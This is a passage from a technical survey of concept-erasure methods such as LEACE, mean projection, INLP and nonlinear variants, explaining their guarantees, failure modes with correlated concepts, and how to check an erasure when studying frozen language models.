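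Both edits move the embeddings horizontally onto a line. Mean projection moves them onto the vertical axis, which is at right angles to the movement, so the projection is orthogonal. LEACE moves them onto the slanted line x₁ = 0.8x₂, so its projection is oblique. Guarding requires only that the embeddings move along δ, so the line can vary, and LEACE uses one that lies closer to the embeddings on average. Belrose and colleagues note that earlier work had assumed that an eraser should be orthogonal, because an orthogonal projection takes each point to the nearest place on a given line. That reasoning applies only when the line is fixed in advance. If x₁ and x₂ were uncorrelated, the best line would be the vertical axis, and LEACE and mean projection would make the same edit.

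An individual embedding can still move further under LEACE than under mean projection. For example, mean projection leaves (0, 1) where it is, while LEACE moves it to (0.8, 1). LEACE minimizes only the expected squared distance over the whole distribution, and only among edits of the form Ph + b that remove the concept.

Belrose and colleagues show that, within those limits, LEACE also minimises the expected squared change when each number in an embedding, or each combination of numbers, gets a different weight. This matters because the numbers have no natural units, and a change in one may affect the network more than the same change in another. Finding the best edit splits into a separate least-squares problem for each number, and weighting a problem does not alter its solution. As a result, LEACE makes the same edit if someone first rescales or mixes the numbers in any reversible way.

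INLP lacks this property. *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* (Jin, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proves this with an example much like the one above. The proof starts with embeddings from which one round of iterative erasure removes the concept, then shears them by adding a multiple of one coordinate to another. The shear loses no information, and deleting one well-chosen dimension would still remove the concept, but the iterative procedure now takes two rounds. This is another reason not to treat the number of rounds as the number of dimensions that a concept occupies.

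A smaller edit does not always preserve more information. In the example, (0, x₂) and (0.8x₂, x₂) contain exactly the same information, since one can compute either from the other. Holstege and colleagues prove a general version of this. If two projections collapse the same directions, a linear classifier trained afterwards without a penalty on its weights makes the same predictions after both. For guarding an attribute, then, choosing LEACE over mean projection may make no difference. The choice matters in causal analysis because the network's weights are frozen. Weights that depend on the first number would receive zero for every sentence after mean projection, but a reasonable estimate of the original value after LEACE. (Holstege and colleagues use the same freedom differently in their own method, SPLINCE, which keeps the embedding's covariance with a chosen task intact.)

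Belrose and colleagues also compared the methods on BERT's embeddings of the biographies. LEACE deleted one dimension and reduced a logistic regression's accuracy at predicting gender to chance. R-LACE came close, while INLP did not reach chance with a small edit, and LEACE was about a hundred times faster. Accuracy at predicting professions fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the gap between men and women shrank from 0.198 to 0.084. When they refitted the profession classifier to the edited embeddings, accuracy recovered to 78.1%, but the gap widened to 0.158, so removing the linear trace of gender did not stop the new classifier from treating men and women differently.

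### What the guarantee covers

The theorem applies to convex losses, which do not include accuracy. Suppose a representation is a single number that equals 1 for 90% of singular subjects and −9 for the rest, and −1 for 90% of plural subjects and 9 for the rest. Both classes have a mean of zero, so the concept is linearly guarded. Yet predicting "singular" whenever the number is positive is right 90% of the time. Logistic regression would not find this rule, because the few extreme values would add so much loss that the best weight is zero.

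Haghighatkhah and colleagues recognized this weakness, warning that outliers can pull a class mean away from most of its members. They proposed a second method that replaces the means with Tukey medians, points chosen to have many embeddings on every side. This method guarantees that even the best linear classifier will make a minimum number of errors, but that minimum is low in high dimensions. For two classes of 7,500 words, with each word represented by 300 numbers, it is 25 errors. The medians also take a lot of computation to find, and the paper recommends using the means in practice.

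The theorem does not cover nonlinear predictors. *LEACE* equalises only the class means, and *MANCE* (2026), which proposes a nonlinear method, points out that a probe can still exploit a difference in variance. After mean projection on the GloVe vectors, a small neural network could still identify the gender of 81.6% of the words.

Even for linear predictors, the guarantee applies only to the dataset as a whole, and a concept can remain easy to predict within part of it. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, studied embeddings of chest X-rays. A hospital might want to hide whether a patient has a chest tube while leaving a collapsed lung detectable, but chest tubes are much more common among patients with a collapsed lung. After LEACE, classifiers could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis.

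This is unavoidable, as He and colleagues prove. Suppose that, within each diagnosis, patients with and without a tube had the same mean embedding. The overall means for patients with and without a tube would then both be weighted averages of the two diagnosis means, with more weight on collapsed lung for patients with a tube. The overall means can only be equal if the two diagnosis means are equal, in which case no linear predictor can detect a collapsed lung either. A researcher therefore has to decide whether the concept should be unpredictable overall or within groups. To make it unpredictable within groups, He and colleagues propose a variant of LEACE. For the sentences with "boy" and "keys", the equivalent check would be to test for the subject's number separately among sentences with a singular noun before the gap and among those with a plural noun.

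The guarantee also holds only for the layer at which the eraser was fitted, and only while the network stays the same. Later layers are nonlinear and can use information that a linear probe misses. An edit at one layer also changes the embeddings at the next, so an eraser fitted there on unedited embeddings may fail. Belrose and colleagues therefore fit erasers in layer order when they erase a concept at every layer, which they call concept scrubbing. They fit each eraser on embeddings that the previous ones have changed. Further training causes a similar problem. *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure* (2026) warns that an encoder that prepares data for transmission can learn to put private information into directions that a fixed eraser does not cover. Its method refits the eraser repeatedly during training.

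### How much data an eraser needs

The theorem is about true means and covariances, but researchers have only estimates. He and colleagues stress that LEACE guards the concept exactly on the sample used for the estimates, but not automatically on other data. The formula guarantees that a linear probe trained to its optimum on that sample will perform at chance, so this result provides no evidence about new sentences.

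The number of labelled embeddings has to be large relative to their dimension. Suppose the class means are 2 apart, as in the example, but each embedding has 768 numbers, uncorrelated within a class and each with a variance of 1. If a researcher estimates the means from 500 singular and 500 plural subjects, the small errors in the 768 numbers give the estimated difference between the means a total error with a squared length of about 4 × 768/1,000, or 3.1. The squared length of the true difference is 4, so deleting the estimated direction would leave about two thirds of the distance between the true means. With 100,000 embeddings, less than a tenth would remain.

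LEACE also needs an estimate of the full covariance matrix, which is unreliable when examples are scarce. A common remedy is shrinkage, which pulls the estimated matrix towards a simpler one. Shrinkage does not compromise the erasure, because an error in the covariance matrix used for whitening only makes the edit larger than necessary. The edit still collapses the right direction as long as the class means are right. When text is plentiful, a program can update the means and covariances as it reads, without storing the embeddings. Belrose and colleagues used about four million tokens to fit their erasers for large language models.

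Unlike an orthogonal projection, LEACE's oblique projection can lengthen a vector, as it does when it moves (0, 1) to (0.8, 1). This caused a problem during concept scrubbing, when embeddings at some layers of some models grew until the computation failed. Belrose and colleagues solved it by adjusting the edit whenever it increases the embeddings' total variance. They mix LEACE's matrix with that of an orthogonal projection that collapses the same directions, in the proportion that restores the original variance. Both matrices reduce the embeddings' covariance with the label to zero, so the mixture does too.

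### Concepts with many values

For a concept with k values, LEACE deletes at most k − 1 dimensions, the most that guarding can require. Belrose and colleagues removed 18 part-of-speech tags from BERT's embeddings by deleting 17 dimensions. After 20 rounds of INLP had deleted 360 dimensions, a classifier could still predict the tags more accurately than by always guessing the most common one. Mean projection also extends to k values, using k − 1 projections. For such concepts, Belrose and colleagues compare LEACE with spectral attribute removal (SAL), which uses an orthogonal projection to delete all the directions in which the embedding covaries with the labels. SAL is the same as mean projection when the concept has two values.

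The concept can also be a quantity, such as a word's position in the sentence. The formula stays the same, but the guarantee is then only that no linear regression can predict the quantity with lower squared error than always guessing its average.

If the concept consists of many quantities, LEACE can remove much more of the representation. In an extreme case from *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (2026), the concept is an entire second embedding. Every direction of the first embedding covaries with something in the second, so LEACE deletes them all and outputs only zeros. Some of those covariances are small, but LEACE removes weak associations as well as strong ones because it requires every covariance to be exactly zero.

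### Editing with and without the label

Like INLP, mean projection and LEACE need labels only to fit the edit, not to apply it to new sentences. But if a new sentence's label is available, a smaller edit is possible. Belrose and colleagues derive Oracle LEACE, which subtracts from each embedding the difference between its class mean and the overall mean. In the two-class example, this shifts every singular embedding by (−1, 0) and every plural one by (1, 0). The mean squared change is 1, compared with 1.36 for ordinary LEACE, and the variation within each class does not change.

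The shift in Oracle LEACE depends on the label, so the edited embeddings can reveal the label. Suppose one number in the embedding is always 0 or 1, and is 1 for 60% of singular subjects and 40% of plural ones, with equal numbers of each. A classifier that used only this number would be right 60% of the time. Oracle LEACE subtracts 0.1 for singular subjects and adds 0.1 for plural ones, which gives both classes a mean of 0.5. But the singular values are now −0.1 and 0.9, and the plural values 0.1 and 1.1, so a nonlinear classifier could tell the classes apart perfectly. EleutherAI, the research group that released the code for both versions, warns that Oracle LEACE can make a concept easier to extract in this way, and recommends ordinary LEACE for anyone who plans to train a deep network on the edited embeddings.

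## What remains of the concept after a linear erasure

LEACE and mean projection give every value of a concept the same mean embedding, but groups with the same mean can still be easy to tell apart. Suppose each embedding is a single number, which is +2 or −2 with equal chance in class A and always 0 in class B. Both classes have a mean of 0, so both methods leave the embeddings unchanged. Checking whether the number is more than 1 away from 0 still identifies the class every time.

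A neural network can apply this rule with two hidden units that compute max(0, x − 1) and max(0, −x − 1). Their sum is 1 for every embedding in class A and 0 for every embedding in class B. If a model contained such units, the erasure would not change its output, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model does not use the concept.

### Nonlinear probes on linearly erased embeddings

Gender information in GloVe word vectors also survives linear erasure. Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (*Kernelized Concept Erasure*, 2022) trained several types of classifier to separate masculine from feminine words, and all were more than 99% accurate on the unedited vectors. After a linear erasure, a linear classifier reached only 54%, but a neural network with one hidden layer still reached 97%. Haghighatkhah and colleagues reported a lower figure of 81.6% after mean projection, which suggests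 the result may depend heavily on the probe and on how researchers prepare the vectors.

Sentence embeddings show smaller but still clear traces. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) applied several earlier erasers, including INLP, to BERT's embeddings and then trained nonlinear probes. Even with the best of these erasers, the probes predicted the writer's race with accuracy 12 percentage points above chance in one collection of tweets and 9 points above in another. For gender in the biographies, accuracy was 8 points above chance.

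### Erasing in the feature space of a kernel

Ravfogel and colleagues tried to remove such traces by extending R-LACE with kernels. A kernel measures the similarity between two embeddings. It equals the dot product of two longer vectors, which hold nonlinear features of the embeddings, such as squares and products of their numbers. In the one-number example, a simple kernel might turn x into the features (x, x²). This puts class A at (2, 4) and (−2, 4), and class B at (0, 0). The class means now differ in the second feature, so a linear method can detect and delete the difference.

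Their method applies R-LACE's game to the features instead of the embeddings and deletes one dimension of the feature space. The computation grows with the fourth power of the number of examples, so they approximate the features with 1,024 numbers. They then have to convert the edited features back into an embedding, but there may be no embedding with those features. In the example, deleting the second feature moves (2, 4) to (2, 0), but no number equals 2 and has a square of 0. They therefore train a neural network to produce an embedding whose features are as close as possible to the edited ones.

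The method gave some protection against classifiers that used the same kernel as the erasure. Their average accuracy at predicting gender was between 49% and 75%, depending on the kernel. The protection did not carry over to other nonlinear classifiers. After erasure with a polynomial kernel, a classifier with the same kernel was 59% accurate, while one whose polynomial kernel had different settings was 98% accurate. A neural network reached 97% after each of the seven erasures, two of which combined several kernels.

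In the one-number example, the deletion leaves class A at (2, 0) and (−2, 0) and class B at (0, 0). The class means are equal, so under a convex loss no linear predictor in this feature space can do better than a constant prediction, but a classifier that squares the first feature can still separate the classes perfectly. Akbari and colleagues point out that linear erasure in a feature space protects only against classifiers that are linear in that space, unless the features have a roughly Gaussian distribution.

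The edits did little other damage. The correlation between word-vector similarity and human ratings was 0.400 before erasure and at least 0.387 after. On BERT's embeddings of the biographies, erasure with a Gaussian kernel lowered accuracy at predicting professions from 76.93% to 74.19%. However, the edits removed the concept only partially, at least from the word vectors.

### How a classifier with many outputs can leak the concept

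Nonlinear traces of a concept can matter even if the only classifier that will receive the edited embeddings is linear. *Log-linear Guardedness and Its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2023) examines log-linear classifiers, which compute one linear score for each class and convert the scores into probabilities. The paper shows that, under certain assumptions, the predictions of a classifier with two classes cannot reveal a linearly guarded concept, but that those of a classifier with more classes can.

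Suppose we try to infer the concept only from a two-class linear classifier's "yes" or "no" outputs for an unrelated task. Apart from always making the same guess, we can only guess A for "yes" and B for "no", or the reverse. Either strategy is itself a linear classifier for the concept, so it can't be more accurate than the best linear classifier. In the one-number example with equally common classes, that limit is 75%, which we reach by guessing A whenever the number is above 1. Equal class means therefore don't limit our guesses to chance accuracy, and proving that nothing leaks requires further assumptions.

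Now suppose the classifier has three classes, called left, middle and right, with these scores:

- left: −2x − 2
- middle: 0
- right: 2x − 2

The highest score is "left" at −2, "middle" at 0 and "right" at 2, so the answer "middle" always means class B and the other two always mean class A. The same construction works for embeddings with many dimensions and any set of clusters. For a cluster with centre m, the score of an embedding h is m·h − ½‖m‖², and the cluster with the nearest centre has the highest score. Each score is a linear function of the embedding and, in the example, has the same average for A and B. The leak appears only when the classifier picks the largest score, which is a nonlinear step.

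This is a worst case, because a classifier trained for a real task leaks the concept only to the extent that its classes line up with such clusters. But the final step of a language model is a log-linear classifier with one class for every token in the vocabulary, so it has many regions that could separate the clusters. If the erasure comes immediately before that step and the researcher compares only the scores of "locks" and "lock", the difference between them is a single linear function, so the two-class limit applies to that comparison, though not to the model's top choice from the whole vocabulary.

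### Matching whole distributions

Newer methods try to make the entire distribution of embeddings the same for every value of the concept. If they succeed, the embedding and the concept are statistically independent, and no classifier, linear or nonlinear, can predict the concept from the embedding better than a constant guess.

Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, erase a concept with an orthogonal projection, as INLP and R-LACE do, but choose the projection to make the class distributions match. Their method, LEOPARD, minimises the maximum mean discrepancy, which is the distance between the class means in the feature space of a kernel. With a Gaussian kernel, this distance is zero only if the two distributions are identical. A second term in the loss keeps the learned matrix close to an orthogonal projection. The user decides how many dimensions to keep. The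 method worked better when they first applied a version of LEACE, because approximate matching can leave a difference between the means.

A projection of the chosen size may not be able to make the distributions match. In the one-number example, the only projection that does so deletes the whole embedding. On BERT's embeddings of the biographies, LEOPARD kept 150 of the 768 dimensions and lowered a neural network's accuracy on gender from 99.4% to 55.9%, compared with 53.5% for always guessing the same gender. Accuracy on professions fell from 80.0% to 65.5%. R-LACE needed to delete only one dimension to stop linear probes from detecting gender in the biographies, so most of this loss comes from trying to stop nonlinear probes.

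A projection can also do worse than a trained neural network. On tweets whose dialect stands in for the writer's race, LEOPARD lowered accuracy on race from 88.0% to 57.2% and accuracy on sentiment from 75.8% to 70.2%. KRaM, an older method that trains a neural network to edit the embeddings, lowered accuracy on race further, to 53.7%, and kept accuracy on sentiment higher, at 73.9%.

Obliviator, the method of Akbari and colleagues, also edits embeddings with a neural network. It relies on the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which extends the covariance condition from the LEACE theorem. It takes the covariances between nonlinear features of the embedding and features of the label, and combines them into a sum of squares. With a suitable kernel, HSIC is zero only if the embedding and the concept are independent. Obliviator works in rounds, and in each round it trains a network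 to minimise

HSIC(ĥ, Z) − a·HSIC(ĥ, h) − b·HSIC(ĥ, h′) − c·HSIC(ĥ, Y)

Here ĥ is the network's output, Z is the concept, h is the original embedding, h′ is the input to the current round, and Y is the label for a task that the embeddings should remain useful for. The numbers a, b and c set the weight of each kind of information, and c is zero if no task labels are available. Between rounds, Obliviator selects features of the output that covary strongly with the information to be kept and have zero covariance with the concept, and these become the input to the next round. Kernelized erasure deletes a direction from a fixed set of features, whereas Obliviator changes the embedding until features computed from the new version no longer covary with the concept.

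Obliviator's training minimises an estimate of HSIC from a sample, so it may not make the embeddings fully independent of the erased concept. In experiments by Akbari and colleagues, however, the accuracy of nonlinear probes fell to about chance. Task accuracy usually fell less when training used task labels, and the loss also varied with the language model. With profession labels and embeddings from a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, Obliviator removed gender with only a mild loss of accuracy on professions. Akbari and colleagues infer that the loss reflects how a particular model entangles the two concepts, and not necessarily a link between them in the world. This can only be part of the explanation, because gender and profession are correlated in the biographies, so embeddings that are independent of gender cannot preserve all the information about profession.

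*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* uses HSIC only to remove the concept, and preserves other information by reconstruction. An encoder e compresses the embedding into a code of 512 numbers, and a decoder d has to rebuild the embedding from the code and the concept's value z. Training minimises

‖h − d(e(h), z)‖² + λ·HSIC(e(h), Z)

where λ sets the strength of the erasure. Because the decoder receives the value separately, the code does not need to include it. According to the paper's main theorem, if the reconstruction is perfect and the code is independent of the concept, the code retains all the other information in the embedding. The proof assumes that this other information is itself independent of the concept, which is not true of profession and gender. In a simulation that broke this assumption by degrees, probes stayed at chance, and the code gradually lost the information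 that was correlated with the concept.

The table compares the three methods on BERT's embeddings of the biographies. A classifier that always guessed the more common gender would be right about 54% of the time.

| Edit | Accuracy on gender | Accuracy on profession | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 80.0% | Saillenfest and Lemberger |
| LEOPARD, 150 dimensions kept | 55.9% | 65.5% | Saillenfest and Lemberger |
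| Obliviator without profession labels | about 56% | about 56% | *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* |
| Obliviator with profession labels | about 56% | about 61% | *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* |
| Encoder and decoder | about 56% | about 74% | *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* |

The figures for Obliviator, the encoder and the decoder all show the best of five training runs, and those for Obliviator come from a paper that proposes a competing method. The probes also differ. LEOPARD was tested with neural networks from the software library scikit-learn, which by default have one hidden layer of 100 units. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* used probes with five hidden layers and warns that weaker probes underestimate what remains.

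Even its own codes are not fully independent of the concept. A test on held-out tweets measured the dependence between the codes and the race labels, using the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), and compared it with the values after shuffling the labels. With samples of 1,000 tweets, the test detected no dependence in any of 20 samples. With 5,000 tweets, it detected dependence in 13 of 20 samples from one collection and 10 of 20 from the other, compared with about one in 20 expected by chance.

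A more basic problem for causal analysis is that a frozen model cannot process Obliviator's output or the encoder's code, because neither is the kind of embedding that its next layer was trained to take as input. The decoder can turn a code back into such an embedding, but only if it is given a value of the concept, which makes the edit a counterfactual intervention. LEOPARD and kernelized erasure return ordinary embeddings.

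### What a new probe can recover and what the frozen model reads

As Canby and colleagues argue in defence of causal probing, a trace of the concept that only a newly trained classifier can find means the concept is not guarded, but it does not invalidate an experiment on a frozen model.

Two experiments in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* show how much the results of a new probe and a frozen classifier can differ, although they tested edits that replace a concept's value instead of removing it. In Meta's language model Llama-2-7B, adding a fixed vector to the last embedding made the frozen prediction head favour words of the opposite gender 92.6% of the time. New probes still identified the original gender from the edited embeddings with 99.3% accuracy, up from 78.1% before the edit.

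The other experiment used toxic and non-toxic prompts in the language model Qwen2.5-7B. One edit, mean matching, shifts the embeddings of one class so that both classes have the same mean. Afterwards, a probe trained on unedited embeddings classified 79.5% of the toxic prompts as non-toxic, but new probes told the original classes apart with 99.2% accuracy, up from 86.8%. The shift probably made the classes easier to distinguish because it depended on the label, as it does in Oracle LEACE.

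So a new probe's success does not show that the frozen model can still recover the concept. But a linear erasure does not guarantee that the model can't recover it either. The layers above the edit are nonlinear, and training may have given them units like the two in the opening example. They may also recover the concept from other tokens. The defence therefore requires evidence about what these particular layers can recover, and the failure of a linear probe is not enough.

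If no classifier, linear or nonlinear, could recover the concept from the edited embedding, the frozen layers could not recover it either, because they are a classifier. If a new nonlinear classifier does recover it, the frozen layers might or might not, so an unchanged output is uninformative.

### Checking an erasure

To check whether an edit has removed the number of the subject, a researcher needs sentences that played no part in fitting the eraser. They can then proceed as follows:

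1. Train several types of probe on unedited embeddings and test them on other unedited embeddings. Drop any probe that does poorly here, since its failure after the edit would mean little.
2. Apply the eraser to all the embeddings. Train new probes of the same types on one part of the edited embeddings, choose their settings on another part and test them on a third.
3. Repeat step 2 with shuffled labels to find out how high the accuracy can get by accident.
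4. Take the nonlinear probes from step 1, without retraining them, and test them on the edited embeddings.

The set of probes should include logistic regression, to confirm the linear erasure on new data, and at least two nonlinear types. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* trains its neural network three times from different starting points and reports the highest accuracy. It also uses a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an embedding according to the most similar training examples. These extra probes can be more accurate than the neural network. On one collection of tweets, where a constant guess was 50.1% accurate, a neural network reached 52.9% and the nearest-neighbour classifier 57.3%. Relying on a weak kernel can lead to a serious underestimate of how much of the concept remains. In the GloVe experiments of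 Ravfogel and colleagues, a classifier with a sigmoid kernel scored 49% after every erasure, even though the neural network scored 97%.

The baseline for the new probes is a constant guess of "singular", which is right for 69.8% of the subjects in Canby and colleagues' data. On 1,000 test sentences, sampling error alone has a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points at that level, so a score of 71% would not show that anything remains. The concept can also remain when a probe does no better than the baseline. If 80% of the subjects were singular in one half of the embedding space and 60% in the other, "singular" would still be the best guess everywhere. Training and testing on equal numbers of singular and plural subjects avoids this problem and makes the baseline 50%.

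Retained probes from step 4 also need to be tested on the balanced test set. If they still separate singular from plural subjects, the edit has probably failed for causal analysis as well as for guarding, since a classifier that never saw the edited embeddings can detect the concept in them. If only the new probes succeed, the embeddings are not guarded, but the edit may still have hidden the concept from the frozen model. If both kinds fail, the result is evidence of removal only for the types of probe used. In the toxicity experiment, one edit matched both the means and the covariances of the classes, and new probes were 71.3% accurate afterwards. When the experimenters mathematically reversed the edit before training the probes, accuracy rose to 84.9%, so the edited embeddings still contained the information.

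## What the removal does to the rest of the representation

Replacing every embedding with zeros prevents any probe from finding the concept, but it also removes all the other information they held. A researcher therefore has to check what else an edit changed before treating a change in output as evidence about grammatical number. The edit may have deleted more dimensions than necessary, weakened other concepts correlated with the target, or altered lengths and distances that later layers depend on.

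### How to find the damage

The rank of the removal is a first sign of whether an edit deletes more than it needs to. Lin彩early guarding grammatical number requires removing only one dimension, so an edit that removes dozens deletes far more than necessary. A researcher can also raise the rank one step at a time and track the accuracy of two probes, one for the target and one for an unrelated concept. If accuracy on the unrelated concept keeps falling after accuracy on the target has reached chance, the extra deletions only do harm.

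Damage to a correlated concept can occur even at the lowest possible rank. Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, measure it with a simple ratio. They score each concept by how far a probe's loss falls below that of the best constant guess. Then they erase concept i with LEACE, fit a new probe for concept j, and compute

r = 1 − (score of j after erasing i) / (score of j before)

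A value of 0 means a new probe can predict j as well as before, and 1 means it cannot predict j at all. Causal analysis also requires probes trained before the edit, which Canby and colleagues use to calculate their selectivity score.

Changes in length can affect the model even if no information is lost. Many language models normalise each embedding, rescaling it to a standard length, before the next computation. Suppose an embedding is (3, 4), with length 5, and an edit sets the first number to zero. The result, (0, 4), has length 4, and rescaling it to length 5 gives (0, 5), so the second number grows by a quarter although the edit did not change it. Comparing the average length of the embeddings before and after the edit reveals this problem. Holstege and colleagues avoided it in their experiments with the Llama models by applying the edit after the final normalisation. Comparing each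 embedding's nearest neighbours before and after the edit, as Haghighatkhah and colleagues did for words, reveals changes in relative distances.

### Two correlated concepts

A two-dimensional embedding illustrates the effect of correlation. Let Z be the grammatical number of the subject and B that of the noun just before the gap, each coded as +1 for singular and −1 for plural. Singular and plural are equally common for each noun, but Z and B have a correlation of 0.6, so they match in 80% of sentences. The embedding's first coordinate is Z plus random noise, and its second is B plus random noise. Each noise term has variance 1 and is independent of everything else.

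Each concept affects only one number. If we could switch the subject from plural to singular and keep everything else the same, only the first number would change. The right deletion for Z is (1, 0).

Mean projection does not find this direction. Among sentences with a singular subject, the average of B is 0.6, because the other noun is usually singular too. The class means for Z are therefore (1, 0.6) and (−1, −0.6), and the method deletes the direction (1, 0.6). Rescaled to length 1, this is (0.86, 0.51). The edit turns an embedding (x₁, x₂) into

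(0.26x₁ − 0.44x₂, −0.44x₁ + 0.74x₂)

The edit changed B's effect on the embedding from (0, 1) to (−0.44, 0.74), which has length 0.86. It changed Z's effect from (1, 0) to (0.26, −0.44), which has length 0.51. About half of Z's effect, which the edit was supposed to remove, therefore remains, and it has spread into the second coordinate, which used to encode only B.

Yet the edit satisfies the LEACE theorem. With a singular subject, the average embedding is Z's remaining effect plus 0.6 times the effect of B, which is correlated with Z. These now cancel exactly, and the same happens for plural subjects. The class means are equal, and the concept is linearly guarded, only because of this cancellation.

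The cancellation holds only on average. A frozen classifier that answers "singular subject" when the first number is positive falls from 84% accuracy before the edit to 48% after it, which looks like successful removal. But the 48% combines 37% accuracy on sentences in which the two nouns match with 92% on those in which they differ, such as "the boy with the keys". When the nouns differ, the edit has made it easier to tell whether the subject is singular or plural.

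Suppose a model chooses its verbs by the second number alone, so it follows the nearest noun and ignores the subject. Removing the subject's number should not affect this model, but after the edit its verbs agree with the nearest noun 69% of the time, down from 84%. Its output also now depends on the subject, because the second number includes −0.44x₁. A researcher who saw the change would probably conclude, wrongly, that the model had been using the subject's number.

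The deletion also shrinks some distances much more than others. The average embeddings for "both singular" and "both plural" sentences were 2.83 apart before the deletion and 0.69 apart after it. The averages for the two kinds of mismatched sentence also started 2.83 apart, but that distance fell only to 2.74.

LEACE collapses the same direction, so it does not solve the problem. It leaves 0.52 of Z's effect and 0.87 of B's, and the frozen reader of B is still right 69% of the time.

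### Balancing the labels first

The problem arises because the average of B differs between singular and plural subjects. A researcher with labels for both concepts can remove this difference before fitting the edit. Out of 1,000 sentences, 800 have matching nouns and 200 do not. Keeping all 200 mismatched sentences and 100 of each matched type gives 400 sentences in which Z and B are uncorrelated. Giving each mismatched sentence four times the weight has the same effect without discarding any sentences.

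In the balanced data, the class means for Z are (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Mean projection now deletes the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged. This removes Z's effect but keeps B's at full length, and a model that follows the nearest noun gives the same answers as before.

This better edit does worse on the usual test for guarding. In the original sentences, the nearest noun still predicts whether the subject is singular or plural, so a new probe that reads only the second number gets this right 70% of the time. That is a leak if the goal is to hide the attribute, but it is harmless for causal analysis, because the probe is using information from the other noun, which the edit was never meant to remove. He et al. faced the same choice with chest tubes and collapsed lungs.

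Correlation also complicates Pont and Garth's ratio. With squared-error loss, B's score on the original data falls by 63% after ordinary mean projection. It falls by 9% after the balanced edit, even though that edit leaves B's number intact, because the subject's number had helped the probe predict B. On balanced data, the balanced edit causes no drop, so a test for damage should use balanced data too.

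Balancing requires labels for the correlated concept, so it can't correct for correlations that nobody has thought of. It also requires enough sentences that break the correlation. If the nouns matched in every sentence, no reweighting could separate their effects, and if they differ in only a few, those few determine much of the estimate.

### How a classifier picks up the wrong features

Mean projection fails in the example because the concepts are correlated across the whole dataset. Methods that learn a direction from a classifier can fail with a much weaker correlation. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove this in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* for a situation that should favour the classifier. Some of the numbers in the embedding encode only the concept, others encode only the main task, and the concept's numbers are enough to classify every example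 correctly. The classifier still gives weight to the task's numbers.

Their proof concerns classifiers that maximise the margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest example. Suppose the first number encodes gender and the second profession. Two people lie near the boundary for gender, at (1, 0.5) and (−1, −0.5). Everyone else has a gender number of 3 or −3 and a profession number of 1 or −1, in all four combinations equally often. A classifier that uses gender alone makes no errors and has a margin of 1. Tilting it to the direction (1, 0.5) raises the margin to 1.12, so training to maximise the margin produces the tilted version, although it is no more accurate. The theorem requires only that the task's numbers also separate the classes among the examples nearest to the boundary.

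INLP would then delete the direction (1, 0.5), which changes each profession number p to 0.8p − 0.4g, where g is the gender number. Two people at (3, 1) and (−3, 1) have the same profession number before the edit, but −0.4 and 2 after it. A frozen classifier that predicts profession from the second number alone treated them alike before. It now gives them opposite answers, even though the edit was meant to stop it from using gender.

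Kumar and colleagues show that further projections cannot undo this mixing, so removing what remains of the concept also removes part of the task information. If the classifier relies only on the numbers that encode the task, the first projection damages the task information and leaves the concept intact. Each additional projection also shortens the embeddings, so enough projections can reduce every embedding to zero.

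Kumar and colleagues conjecture that any method based on a probing classifier will fail in similar ways. The theorem applies less directly to mean projection. In the gender example, with a thousand people away from the boundary, the difference between the class means points almost exactly along (1, 0), because two unusual people barely affect an average. Methods based on class means avoid the tilt caused by a few examples, but correlation across the whole dataset can still affect them, as in the example with the two nouns.

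### Testing removal on a classifier that ignores the concept

To test whether these failures occur in practice, Kumar and colleagues trained each of their classifiers on examples that all had the same value of the concept, so that the classifier had no reason to use it. A perfect removal should leave such a "clean" classifier's accuracy unchanged.

Three tests used the language model RoBERTa, a relative of BERT. In one, the task was to tell whether one sentence contradicts another, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "no" and "never". The other two used tweets, with the author's gender or race as the concept. A fourth test used artificial sentences. Its task was to detect number words such as "fifteen", and the concept was sentence length. In each test, the experimenters varied how often the task label and the concept label agreed, from 50% (no correlation) upwards,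 then ran INLP with the task classifier frozen.

On the artificial sentences, accuracy eventually fell to 50%, the level of random guessing, at every degree of correlation. It fell faster when the correlation was stronger. For contradictions, INLP reduced the classifier to guessing whenever there was any correlation. On both sets of tweets, accuracy ended below 60%.

Stopping INLP early did not avoid the damage. With labels that agreed 80% of the time, the classifier for artificial sentences first lost accuracy around the seventh round. By then, changing a sentence's length changed the predicted probability by about 25%, more than before the removal. INLP had made the classifier depend on a concept it had previously ignored, as mean projection did to the imaginary model that follows the nearest noun.

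These results bear on amnesic probing, which treats a loss of accuracy after removal as evidence that the model used the concept. In these experiments, accuracy fell even though the classifiers did not use the concept. Canby and colleagues object that earlier critics tested what a model can learn with further training. That objection does not apply to the main INLP experiments, because Kumar and colleagues kept the task classifier frozen and retrained it only in a supplementary experiment.

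The case for limiting the conclusion to INLP, the method they tested, is stronger. INLP usually deletes many more directions than necessary, and the most severe losses came after many rounds. The experiments show that when a concept correlates with the task, a drop in accuracy after INLP is weak evidence that the classifier used the concept. They do not show how much a single deletion by mean projection or LEACE would have damaged the same classifiers. The 2025 rerun of amnesic probing is closer to that question.

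Kumar and colleagues also tested adversarial training, in which a network learns its task while a second classifier is trained to detect the concept in its embeddings. This reduced the network's reliance on negation words but did not eliminate it, and made no significant difference on the tweets. Reliance can remain because, as they prove, two embeddings can fool the second classifier equally well even though one still depends on the concept, and that one may have a larger margin on the main task.

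For real data, where nobody knows which numbers encode the concept, they propose a spuriousness score. It looks at the minority group, the examples in which the usual pairing of task and concept breaks down, such as contradictions without negation words:

spuriousness = |1 − A / A*|

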